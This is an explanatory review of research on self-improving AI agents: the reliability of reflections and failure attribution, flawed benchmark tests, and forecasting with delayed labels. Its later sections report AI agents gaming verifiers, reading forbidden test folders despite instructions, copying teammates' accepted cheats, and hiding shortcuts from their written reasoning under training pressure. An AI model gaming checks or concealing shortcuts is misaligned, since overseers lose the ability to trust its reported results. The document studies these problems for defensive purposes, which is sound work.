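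The 86% is partly a result of the prompt, which includes the task and an instruction to use exact names. A reflection can also mention the mug and still misidentify the cause of the failure. "Nothing happens" doesn't show why the action failed. The agent may have been standing in the wrong place, holding the wrong thing or typing an invalid command, and the model has to guess which.

The extra solved task suggests that seeing the symptom can help. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and for three trials it followed a search route that seems to have come from a different room layout. Once its prompt showed the action that had failed, it looked for another lamp and solved the task in four trials.

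By comparison, GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its ordinary reflections, without any extraction, but still solved only two of the 16 tasks. In one environment, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans, then entered lines from the plans as if they were commands, for nine trials in a row.

Dixit and colleagues also tried extraction on four programming problems from HumanEval, where the program reports the failed assertion and the error type. All 18 resulting reflections mentioned the error. The agent solved two of the four problems both before and after the change, but failed one it had previously solved.

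Code can also miss the problems it is supposed to find. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes fixed rules for labelling the tool calls of agents that read technical datasheets. The rules agreed with a person on 24 of 27 cases but caught only three of the six that the person considered problems. The sample is tiny, but an extractor that lists only the failures it recognises could lead the model to overlook the one that mattered.

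### How often is a diagnosis right?

Checking whether a reflection mentions an object is a crude test of its truth. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test, using 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, simulated households and travel planning. For each recording, a model has to decide whether anything went wrong, find the steps where it did and explain the mistake. Before explaining the mistake, the model is told which steps went wrong, so that an error in finding them doesn't affect the explanation.

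| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether anything needed improving | 95% | 94% |
| Average overlap between its steps and the marked steps | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Chose the right kind of mistake, given the steps | 45% | 56% |
| Average score for its explanation, given the steps | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The overlap is the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in at least one of them. If a model outputs "steps 10 to 19" and the mistake ran from 15 to 24, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the explanations from 0 to 1.

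Both models easily notice that something went wrong, which is information a failure label already provides, but they struggle with the other two questions. When Huang, Cheng and colleagues required correct answers to all three questions in a row, each model succeeded on fewer than 30% of the recordings. Neither model is recent, so current models may do better.

A second experiment tested whether a correct diagnosis helps. An agent first learned from a recording that contained a certain mistake. The researchers then placed it just before a point where an earlier agent had made a similar mistake, and checked whether it did the same. For mistakes confined to a single step, the results were:

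| The model's reading of the earlier mistake | Avoided the later one |
|---|---|
| Right steps, right explanation | 48.5% |
| Right steps, wrong explanation | about 21% |
| Wrong steps, or no mistake noticed | 39.6% |

The paper doesn't report the middle figure, but it follows from the paper's group sizes and averages. Agents seem to have done worse with a wrong explanation of the right event than with one that missed the event altogether. Perhaps a wrong explanation attached to a real mistake is more likely to come up, and to seem relevant, when the agent is about to make that mistake again. Some mistakes may also be both hard to explain and hard to avoid. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it didn't vary the explanations while holding the mistakes fixed.

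The answer key in BenchTrace is itself a judgement. Two models annotated each recording, and a person resolved their disagreements about the important mistakes. On two of the six tasks, the models agreed only weakly about what kind of mistake had occurred. Human annotators also disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps that they thought caused failures in teams of agents. Of the steps marked by at least one person, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

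Disagreement among people doesn't explain all of the models' errors, though. In *ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe behaviour by agents, people matched the final label for the type of failure about 67% of the time on a sample of 50 trajectories. The best model scored 16.5% on the benchmark.

### Finding the step that lost the task

Researchers can study causes without relying on anyone's reading of the transcript. *FALAT* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing failures, defines a decisive error as one whose correction would recover the final outcome. Shen and colleagues ran something close to the experiment this definition suggests by restarting an agent from many points in its own failed attempts.

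Let V(t) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the state it was in after step t. The cost of step t is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t).

If the agent succeeds in 10 of 16 restarts from just before step 12 and in 2 of 16 from just after it, step 12 lowered its chance of success by an estimated 0.5. A failed attempt ends with V = 0, so the drops across all its steps add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. Some drops are negative, because the agent regained some of the chance it had lost earlier.

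Shen and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as an agent on software issues from SWE-bench Verified. They chose issues that the agent solved in two to six of eight tries, because a mistake can't lower the chance of success on an issue the agent never solves. They restored the agent's files and history at points along 47 failed attempts and let it continue from there, 15,576 times in all. The software's own tests decided whether each continuation succeeded. Four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) separately read each failed attempt and named its first mistake.

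| Where the models placed the first mistake | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop in the chance of success | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After the drop, but before the task was practically lost | 45 |
| After the task was practically lost | 43 |
| No mistake | 26 |

At 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. Restarting at a step a model named lowered success by 3 to 8 points, whereas Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at a point chosen from the measured chances would raise it from 44% to 57%.

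This doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were false. Shen and colleagues asked for the first mistake, and an agent can make a real mistake early on, recover from it and fail the task later for another reason. Many labelled steps also had only 16 restarts on each side, so the experiment would miss small drops in the chance of success. In some failures, that chance falls gradually over many steps and no single step is decisive. But the models' labels were no more accurate when there was one sharp drop, where a decisive step should be easiest to find.

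The human annotator did little better, placing only 2 of 30 answers at the largest drop, so part of the problem is the method. A transcript shows what the agent did, but not what it would have done next from each point, and the damaging step may look reasonable. For example, when an agent adopts a wrong theory of a bug, no error message appears until perhaps ten steps later, and readers focus on that later step.

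Agreement between models doesn't help much in deciding which diagnosis to trust. GPT-5.5 and o3 chose the same step in 21 of 57 attempts, while the two GPT-6 models agreed in 52. But the GPT-6 models were nearly always wrong about the decisive step, so their agreement mostly shows that they read transcripts in the same way.

Other tests give much higher scores because their targets are easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks that include planted errors, whose location is known exactly. In 311 household tasks, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found the planted error 56% to 59% of the time. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found all 311, so the planted errors evidently had a recognisable style. On another benchmark, with 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 found the labelled step 54.5% of the time and the classifier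 found it 20% of the time.

Training a model to locate errors can teach it to rely on the style of the text instead. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the household labels scored almost 100%. But in the runs with planted errors, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the error. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after that point, without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, compared with at most nine points for untrained judges.

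Reading the transcript in a more structured way helps somewhat. FALAT traces which steps depended on which earlier ones, instead of asking a model to scan the whole transcript. On a set of hand-built multi-agent systems, it found the labelled step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. *DeFA* (2026) also traces dependencies, and improved on other methods by 7.6 to 9.8 points. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model lists conditions that a correct attempt should satisfy. The system then checks every step against them, and a judge sees the results before choosing a step. These scores all measure agreement with labels, and Shen and colleagues' results leave open whether the labels identify causes.

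### What does reading the failures add?

If diagnoses are so unreliable, the gains from reflection may come from selection instead. An optimiser that writes several pieces of advice and keeps the one with the best score will tend to improve even if it never reads a failed attempt. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, separated the effect of selection from the effect of reading failures. A larger model wrote notes for a small customer-service agent, Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights never changed. In one condition, the larger model read the agent's failed trajectories. In the other, a fixed sentence replaced the trajectories, but the process of writing, testing and keeping notes was the same.

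On 2,997 single decisions, such as whether to change a customer's address or ask first, the agent scored:

| Notes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Written without seeing failures | 76.8% |
| Written after reading failures | 80.9% |

Reading the failures added 4.0 points after rounding (95% interval 2.3 to 5.7), while about 60% of the total 10.5-point gain came from the process without them. Comparing the finished notes with no notes, as is usual, would have made the whole gain look like learning from mistakes. The writer also knew the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so the result shows that failures can help a model phrase a known rule for a weaker model. It doesn't show that a model can discover an unknown cause.

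The gain didn't carry over to full conversations. The agent completed 82.9% of them with no notes and 81.6% with the notes based on failures, a difference well within chance. The notes did prevent the mistake they targeted, which was changing an order's items before its address. The agent did this in six conversations without the notes and in none with them. A correct diagnosis that the agent acts on can still leave the score unchanged if the mistake is rare.

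In a separate test on tool use, Mitra and Saluja gave the agent a note with no advice in it, which said roughly that it could call functions and should handle each request and then reply. This raised its score by 4.5 points, more than either set of learned lessons did, which suggests that a higher score is not proof of a good diagnosis. The comparison was exploratory, and many of the test items had faulty scoring, so the 4.5-point gain may not be reliable. But a neutral note is an easy control to add, and studies of reflection seldom include one.

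Successes are also worth explaining. In *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) had agents carry out simulated science experiments, where the environment awards points for each completed part of a task. Reflecting after each completed part, as well as after failures, raised GPT-4o's score from 44.9 to 54.6 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 24.6 to 32.5. An explanation of a success can be just as false as one of a failure, since the agent may credit a step that made no difference. But the steps before a completed part were at least sufficient to complete it, whereas a failure at the end of 150 steps is very weak evidence about any one of them.

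### Should explanations earn a reward?

Models diagnose failures badly, and one way to try to improve them is to reward good explanations. GRSD does this on a small scale, using scores from a model judge. The judge sees the explanation and the transcript, but not the cause of the failure. A false explanation that is specific, useful-sounding and consistent with the label could therefore score as well as a true one, and training would then produce more of whatever the judge scores highly.

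Training pressure on what a model writes can make its writing a less accurate account of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but among the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

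Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while it learned to talk about shortcuts less. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept talking about them roughly as much as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decrease.

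That run concerned reasoning written during a task, and none of these studies tested whether the result applies to reflections written afterwards. There is reason to expect a similar effect, because if a grader marks down reflections that admit to a shortcut, the easiest way to improve the score is to leave out the admission. The two cases also differ, because the model can't change a reflection's outcome label, and rewarding accurate detail isn't the same as penalizing the mention of something. GRSD's judge also checks explanations against the trajectory, which should catch some omissions.

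Training may still affect the text even if the reward doesn't depend on it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how this could happen when penalties apply only to a model's final answer. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer can also reinforce the reasoning.

A safer reward would depend on what happens when an agent acts on the explanation. If a reflection blames a particular step and proposes a different one, the system could restart the agent just before that step, with the proposal in its prompt, and count the successes. It would need a second set of restarts with a neutral note for comparison, because resampling alone sometimes fixes a failure. With 16 restarts in each set, testing one explanation takes 32 runs. The environment has to be exactly repeatable, and Shen and colleagues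 could rebuild only 70 of the 94 attempts they tried. The test would also pass a reflection that gave the wrong reason but included a useful fact, like Reflexion's note about the lamp.

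## Can a deterministic label be wrong or gamed?

A deterministic label can be wrong every time, and an agent can learn to pass the test that produces it without doing the task. Rerunning the test won't reveal either problem, because it will give the same result. The test's *validity*, whether a pass means the agent did the task, depends on what the test checks. On one widely used coding benchmark, stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the official tests.

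### A wrong patch that always passes

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a real case from SWE-bench Verified. Django, a framework for building websites, had to start a database program and give it a password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. These settings must be text, so the developers' own fix converted the password first. In simplified form:

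```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Twenty-five patches by AI agents left out the conversion:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The official test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so all 25 passed. A password stored as a number would have made them fail, but the test never tried one. A reflecting agent might then store a record like this invented one:

| Field | Content |
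|---|---|
| Label | Success |
| Evidence | All tests pass |
| Explanation | To give a database program a setting, copy the environment and assign the configured value directly. |

Suppose the agent's next task is to pass the database's port in the same way. Developers often store a port as a number, such as 5432, so copying the earlier patch would crash the program. Locking the label before the model writes its explanation would not prevent this, because the explanation fits the evidence, which is accurate but incomplete.

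### How often are benchmark tests wrong?

SWE-bench takes its tests from the changes developers made to fix each issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files modified in those changes, so it may miss things that a different patch breaks.

Yu and colleagues used a model to help write stronger tests, then ran them on 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure of 26.8%, based on a search for tests that the developers' fix passes but a previously passing patch fails. Some of those patches may still be acceptable, because an issue can allow more than one behaviour.

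The share of wrong patches that the original tests pass is higher than either figure. Thirty agents each attempted 500 issues, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If those 3,959 patches and the 2,184 were all wrong, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%.

Tests also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of it.

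In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails immediately. A reflective agent might then abandon a sound approach or store the advice to define `get_annotation`, which helps pass this test but is unrelated to the bug.

Strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description left out, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from Django's release notes.

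OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, while investigator agents working with a researcher counted 200. The problem the reviewers cited most often was tests that could pass incomplete work, which affected 9.4% of the benchmark.

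Faulty labels may also affect the earlier evidence on self-grading. Kaddour and colleagues measured overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro, so some attempts that their agents judged successful and the benchmark labelled as failures may have been correct. If 30% of all attempts were correct but labelled as failures, which is a very generous assumption, the three models' success rates would rise from 22–35% to 52–65%. The agents' average estimates, which were 61–77%, would each still be above the corrected rate for the same model, though Claude's only by about four points. Faulty labels could therefore explain much of the measured overconfidence on this benchmark, but not all of it.

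### When the agent learns the check

A check that tests something other than the task can also teach an agent the wrong thing. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, studied this with a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot by writing code. Over five rounds, after each batch of attempts at a task, a second agent running Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and memory notes for that task.

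In one condition, the second agent saw the record of each attempt and whether the attempt had succeeded. In the other, the agent could also read the success check's code, the attempt's score and the stages the attempt had passed. The researchers then tested each finished library on 20 new layouts per task.

On 16 of the 25 tasks, the check didn't match the instruction. For these, the researchers wrote a new check that examined only what the instruction asked for, and used it to judge the same attempts again.

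| Tasks and check | Saw only success or failure | Also read the original check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks with a matching check | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 tasks with a mismatch, original check | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| The same attempts at those 16 tasks, new check | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reading the check nearly doubled the score on the mismatched tasks, but the advantage disappeared under the new check. In the clearest case, the instruction was to press red buttons a certain number of times and then a blue one to confirm, but the original check required two blue presses, one after each group of red ones. The library written by the agent that had read this rule passed all 20 layouts under the original check and none under the new one. The other library passed none under the original check and 19 under the new one.

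The original labels included both false failures and false successes, if we accept the new check as the standard. For the success-only libraries, 64 of the 231 attempts labeled as failures had carried out the instruction. For the other libraries, 27 of the 165 attempts labeled as successes had not.

Three tasks account for 53 of those 64 false failures, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes. The gap between the conditions shrank by 25.9 points under the new check, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 54.4. The researchers wrote the new check themselves, and some of the original rules contained information that should have been in the instruction.

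A further experiment supports their interpretation. On ten of the tasks, the second agent read the new check instead. Its libraries scored 65.0% under that check but 13.5% under the original. Part of that gap was inevitable, since the original check had extra rules the agent had never seen.

Access to the check also changed the explanations. In the ten libraries the researchers examined for each condition, 19 of 55 notes cited the check's code when the agent had read it, compared with none of 53 when it hadn't. One note advised the robot not to pick up a broom that the instruction told it to use, because the check didn't require it. In another case, the gripper kept closing on nothing. The agent that saw only success or failure traced this to a half-open gripper and wrote a rule to open it fully, while the agent with access to the check described the symptom and kept the faulty movement.

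The extra score didn't carry over to ten new tasks. The robot succeeded in 65 of 200 attempts with no library, 80 with success-only libraries and 71 with the others.

These results complicate the case for giving a model detailed evidence about a failure, because that evidence also describes the check. Reading the check made little difference when it matched the instruction. The risk arises when the two differ, and developers often don't know where they do.

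### When the agent games the check

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It can be accidental, but agents sometimes do it against explicit instructions.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked their self-rewriting agent to fix a fault in which the underlying model wrote out the results of tests it had never run. An unchanging program scored each new version from 0 to 2. One version scored a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of changes without fixing the fault. Another made real progress but scored 1.67, so a system that kept the highest-scoring version would have kept the wrong one.

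The agent couldn't see the scoring code in that run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when it could, so hiding the code helped but didn't prevent gaming. An agent that can't edit a score may still be able to influence the evidence used to calculate it.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often current models take a forbidden shortcut. They put the reference solution and the official tests for 89 command-line tasks within the agents' reach, and software recorded whether an agent accessed them. These are the rates for three of the five models:

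| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

An explicit ban on reading the folder reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to zero, but Gemini still read it in 16.3% of runs. These rates may undercount reward hacking because the software detects only the planted shortcuts. But reading the folder isn't always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

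A model's cheating rate depends on the benchmark. When Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on two other benchmarks, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and at most 2% in the other. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

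### How one accepted cheat spreads

A gamed label does more damage if other agents can see the attempt that earned it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions banned cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests.

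| What GPT-5.6 Luna saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the rise from 4% to 94% is very large, and the label clearly caused part of it, since agents copied the same cheat less often when the record didn't show it as accepted.

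This means one false success in a shared memory of "successful" attempts could change the behavior of many later agents. An agent's private memory isn't safe either. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

Correcting the label may not be enough, because the record still shows a cheat that works. This could be a problem for systems such as ReasoningBank and ExpeL, which learn from failures as well as successes. Removing the cheat from everything agents can retrieve would be safer, although Vaid didn't test this.

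Written lessons may spread cheating less than code does. In one test, fresh agents received only an earlier agent's notes and then worked on a different problem. Of those whose notes came from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated, compared with 32% otherwise. A memory search is riskier than this test suggests because it looks for entries about similar problems.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to cheating. No honest program could pass, so the record could never contain an honest success for agents to copy, whereas most memories would contain many. Models also differ in how they respond. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw the accepted cheat.

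Shared memories can still be useful when the labels are good. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a store that turns only strongly verified successes into reusable skills, with links to the evidence. The store raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points on three benchmarks. The gains were largest on tasks that the agent supplying the skills had already solved. How to learn from tasks that agent fails remains an open question.

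### What better checks cost

**Hidden tests** make a check harder to game. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined those features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. On projects of more than 25,000 lines, the gap between visible and hidden scores reached 100 points in the worst case, and longer searches didn't reliably reduce it. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, though some of it probably comes from agents trying and failing to make the features work together.

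A hidden test can still be invalid. The SWE-bench tests that passed so many wrong patches were already hidden from the agents. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that hidden tests did little to improve cheating detection, while a model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Hiding tests also gives an agent less to learn from, because it can't see why it failed.

Varied tests can reveal whether a skill works beyond the original tasks. *VISE* (2026) compares agents' scores on original tasks with their scores on variants that changed the tasks' presentation, data or requirements. With skills from a method called SkillEvolver, scores fell from 62.8 on the original tasks to 53.8 on the variants, while with skills from Self-Refine they fell only from 60.5 to 58.6. With skills from CoEvoSkills, scores fell from 49.4 to 36.6, below the 41.1 that agents scored on the variants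 without any skill.

More tests also create more chances to reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues revised or removed new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch. To avoid this, *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a model writes checks for agent tasks, instructs the model to check only results the task description requires. *SWE-Proof* proposes mathematical proofs, which could cover every possible input, but only if someone first writes a correct formal specification.

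**Separate checks for learning and acceptance** let an agent see detailed feedback without seeing the test that decides what enters memory. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and the sealed gate in the Atari experiments used a similar separation. If each check passed 36% of wrong results and their mistakes were independent, 13% would pass both. If both checks passed the same wrong results, the figure would stay at 36%. Adding a second check also rejects more correct results. Two independent checks that each reject 10% of them would together reject 19%.

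**Human spot checks** can find faults that none of the automated tests cover. If a share *q* of the stored successes is false, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 20% of recorded successes are false, ten random checks will find at least one 89% of the time. If 1% are false, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. That is a lot of work if each case needs several engineers, as it did in OpenAI's audits. Finding one bad record also doesn't remove the others, so it makes sense to start with the memories that agents retrieve most often.

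### Is a gamed label worse than an honest self-grade?

It depends on how often the agent games the check. Suppose the check has leniency ℓ when nobody games it, and the agent games it in a share *g* of the failures that it would otherwise catch. Its leniency becomes

ℓ + (1 − ℓ)g.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified let through an estimated 36% of failures. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, accepting every patch that a model rated at least 70% likely to work would have let through 72%. On these figures, the tests would let through as many failures as the model only if the agent gamed them in about 56% of the failures they would otherwise catch. The figures come from different benchmarks with their own faulty labels, so 56% is only a rough guide. Still, occasional gaming doesn't make self-grading the better choice, though gaming on the scale Vaid observed after a cheat was accepted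 easily could.

A single gamed label can be worse than an honest mistake. A grader's output may indicate uncertainty when the grader is mistaken, but a gamed test returns an ordinary pass, which the memory presents as verified. The agent can also reuse the method that worked on that check to get the same false verdict.

External labels are easier to correct than a model's self-grades, provided the system has kept the original work. Once Yu and colleagues had better tests, they could retest thousands of old patches and correct their labels. A developer who discovers that a model graded itself too generously still needs another way to find out which grades were wrong.

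A system can also combine the outcome label with the agent's report, using the report to question a pass but never to turn a failure into a success. When Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the tests, for example, the system could have kept the attempt out of memory until someone reviewed it. This wouldn't catch an agent that hides its shortcut, and it would stop working if agents learned in training that disclosure lowers their reward.

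## What can stand in where no deterministic outcome exists?

No test can settle whether an essay is good, whether career advice was sound, or which of two research ideas deserves a year of work. Other tasks have a definite outcome, but it comes too late to label the attempt right away. For example, a forecast about a vote in March can't be labeled until the vote has taken place.

The substitutes that work best rely on something the model didn't produce, such as the eventual outcome of an event, a retrieved document or a visible crash. A second opinion from a stronger model, or from several, helps much less than one might expect. Judge models can help improve a single draft, but in the main experiment on longer training, the models being trained learned to exploit the judges.

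### Leaving the label blank

If an event will eventually settle the question, a system can store the attempt without a label and add one later. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe a forecasting system that does this every day:

1. At 20:00, it collects questions whose answers should appear the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range.
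2. The agent searches the web and gives a probability for each event. The system saves the searches and the forecast, with no label.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, adds the label and calculates a reward.
4. It uses the completed records to update the model's weights.

The reward is −(p − z)², where *p* is the forecast and *z* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If the event's true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

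q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q, so it does best by reporting the probability it expects. An agent that grades itself is not penalized for overstating its chances.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 500 questions a day. After eight days, they tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration had generally improved.

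The main drawback is missing answers. Over five days, an average of 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. This wastes data and could skew training if postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest. Keeping these questions and leaving their labels blank for longer would be an improvement.

### Learning from events that are already over

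A developer can avoid the wait by using events that have already resolved. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on 1,028 such events, but let it search only articles available by the date of each forecast. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised their outcomes. The agent forecast each event on several dates, and the event's outcome labelled all of those forecasts.

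| | Equal odds for every option | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo, Brier score | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Forecast-Dojo, top choice correct | 22.9% | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| FutureX, Brier score | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |
| FutureX, top choice correct | 30.6% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

Before training, the model's top choice on Forecast-Dojo was right nearly twice as often as chance, but its Brier score was only slightly better than it would have been if every option were given equal probability, so its probabilities were evidently poor even when its top choice was reasonable. Ye and colleagues found that training improved both the evidence the agent collected and the probabilities it drew from that evidence.

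Ye and colleagues also found that a standard training method can distort forecasts even when the labels are correct. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and scores vary twice as much when it doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread halves the weight of those cases, so training pushes the forecast towards 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or 82%. Ye and colleagues left out the division, and when they put it back, the probabilities got worse while the accuracy of the top choice barely changed.

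In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-32B on outcomes, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model did better than a related model seven times its size.

### What can one outcome teach?

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a correctly recorded outcome. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so a good forecast will often look like a mistake. This is a bigger problem for written lessons, which may depend on just one outcome, than for training, which averages over many.

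*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this problem with a memory called FoCo. After each week's questions resolve, the agent reads evidence published later and explains what would have pointed to the real outcome. A model compares this explanation with the agent's original reasoning and looks for lessons that recur across questions. It then updates a list of useful factors for each type of question and advice on how confident to be.

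These were GPT-5-mini's Brier scores on two sets of questions:

| Memory | Prophet Arena | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.241 |
| Reflexion | 0.150 | 0.203 |
| FoCo without weekly updates | 0.083 | 0.203 |
| FoCo with weekly updates | 0.075 | 0.187 |

The Reflexion agent also learned from true outcomes, so better labels don't explain FoCo's lead. The difference is how the memory organised its lessons. On Prophet Arena, most of the gain was present without the weekly updates.

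Oddly, the agent without memory scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena when it could read evidence from after the event, while FoCo scored better, at 0.075, without that evidence. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight made the agent without memory overconfident. They may be right, but another group needs to confirm the size of FoCo's gain.

The same approach can work for numerical forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises forecasts to account for particular events. The agent writes to memory only after comparing its revision with what happened, and it records how large the event's effect was and how the revision should have been calibrated.

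### What must a substitute get right?

In many tasks, no outcome ever arrives, or the agent needs a label before one does. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured inflated grades in stored answers and database queries, and worked out what another source of verdicts needs in order to correct those grades.

As before, *U* is the ground truth, *r* is the model's own grade and b = r − U is its grading error. Let *V* be the substitute's score and v = V − U its error. Asadolahi and colleagues set two requirements:

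- V must correlate strongly with U, so the substitute tracks the truth.
- v must correlate only weakly with b, so the substitute doesn't repeat the model's mistakes.

Labels assigned by coin flip have errors unrelated to the model's, but they carry no information about which answers are correct. A stronger model may be right more often overall, but if it makes the same mistakes as the first model, it will approve the answers that need correcting.

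To see why both requirements matter, suppose a system moves each stored grade part of the way towards the substitute's score. Write the substitute's error as v = βb + η, where β measures how strongly it repeats the model's error and η is unrelated noise. If the system moves each grade by a fraction α, the new error is

(1 − α(1 − β))b + αη.

When β = 1, the first term is still *b*, whatever α is, so the correction adds noise and removes nothing. For smaller β, the best choice of α removes this share of the variation in the grading error:

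(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + n),

where *n* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of *b*. If n = 0.25, a substitute that repeats none of the error can remove 80% of the variation. That falls to 50% at β = 0.5 and to 14% at β = 0.8.

### A comparison of checkers

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several substitutes on the 300 factual answers, mentioned earlier, that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

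| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| The same model as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 |
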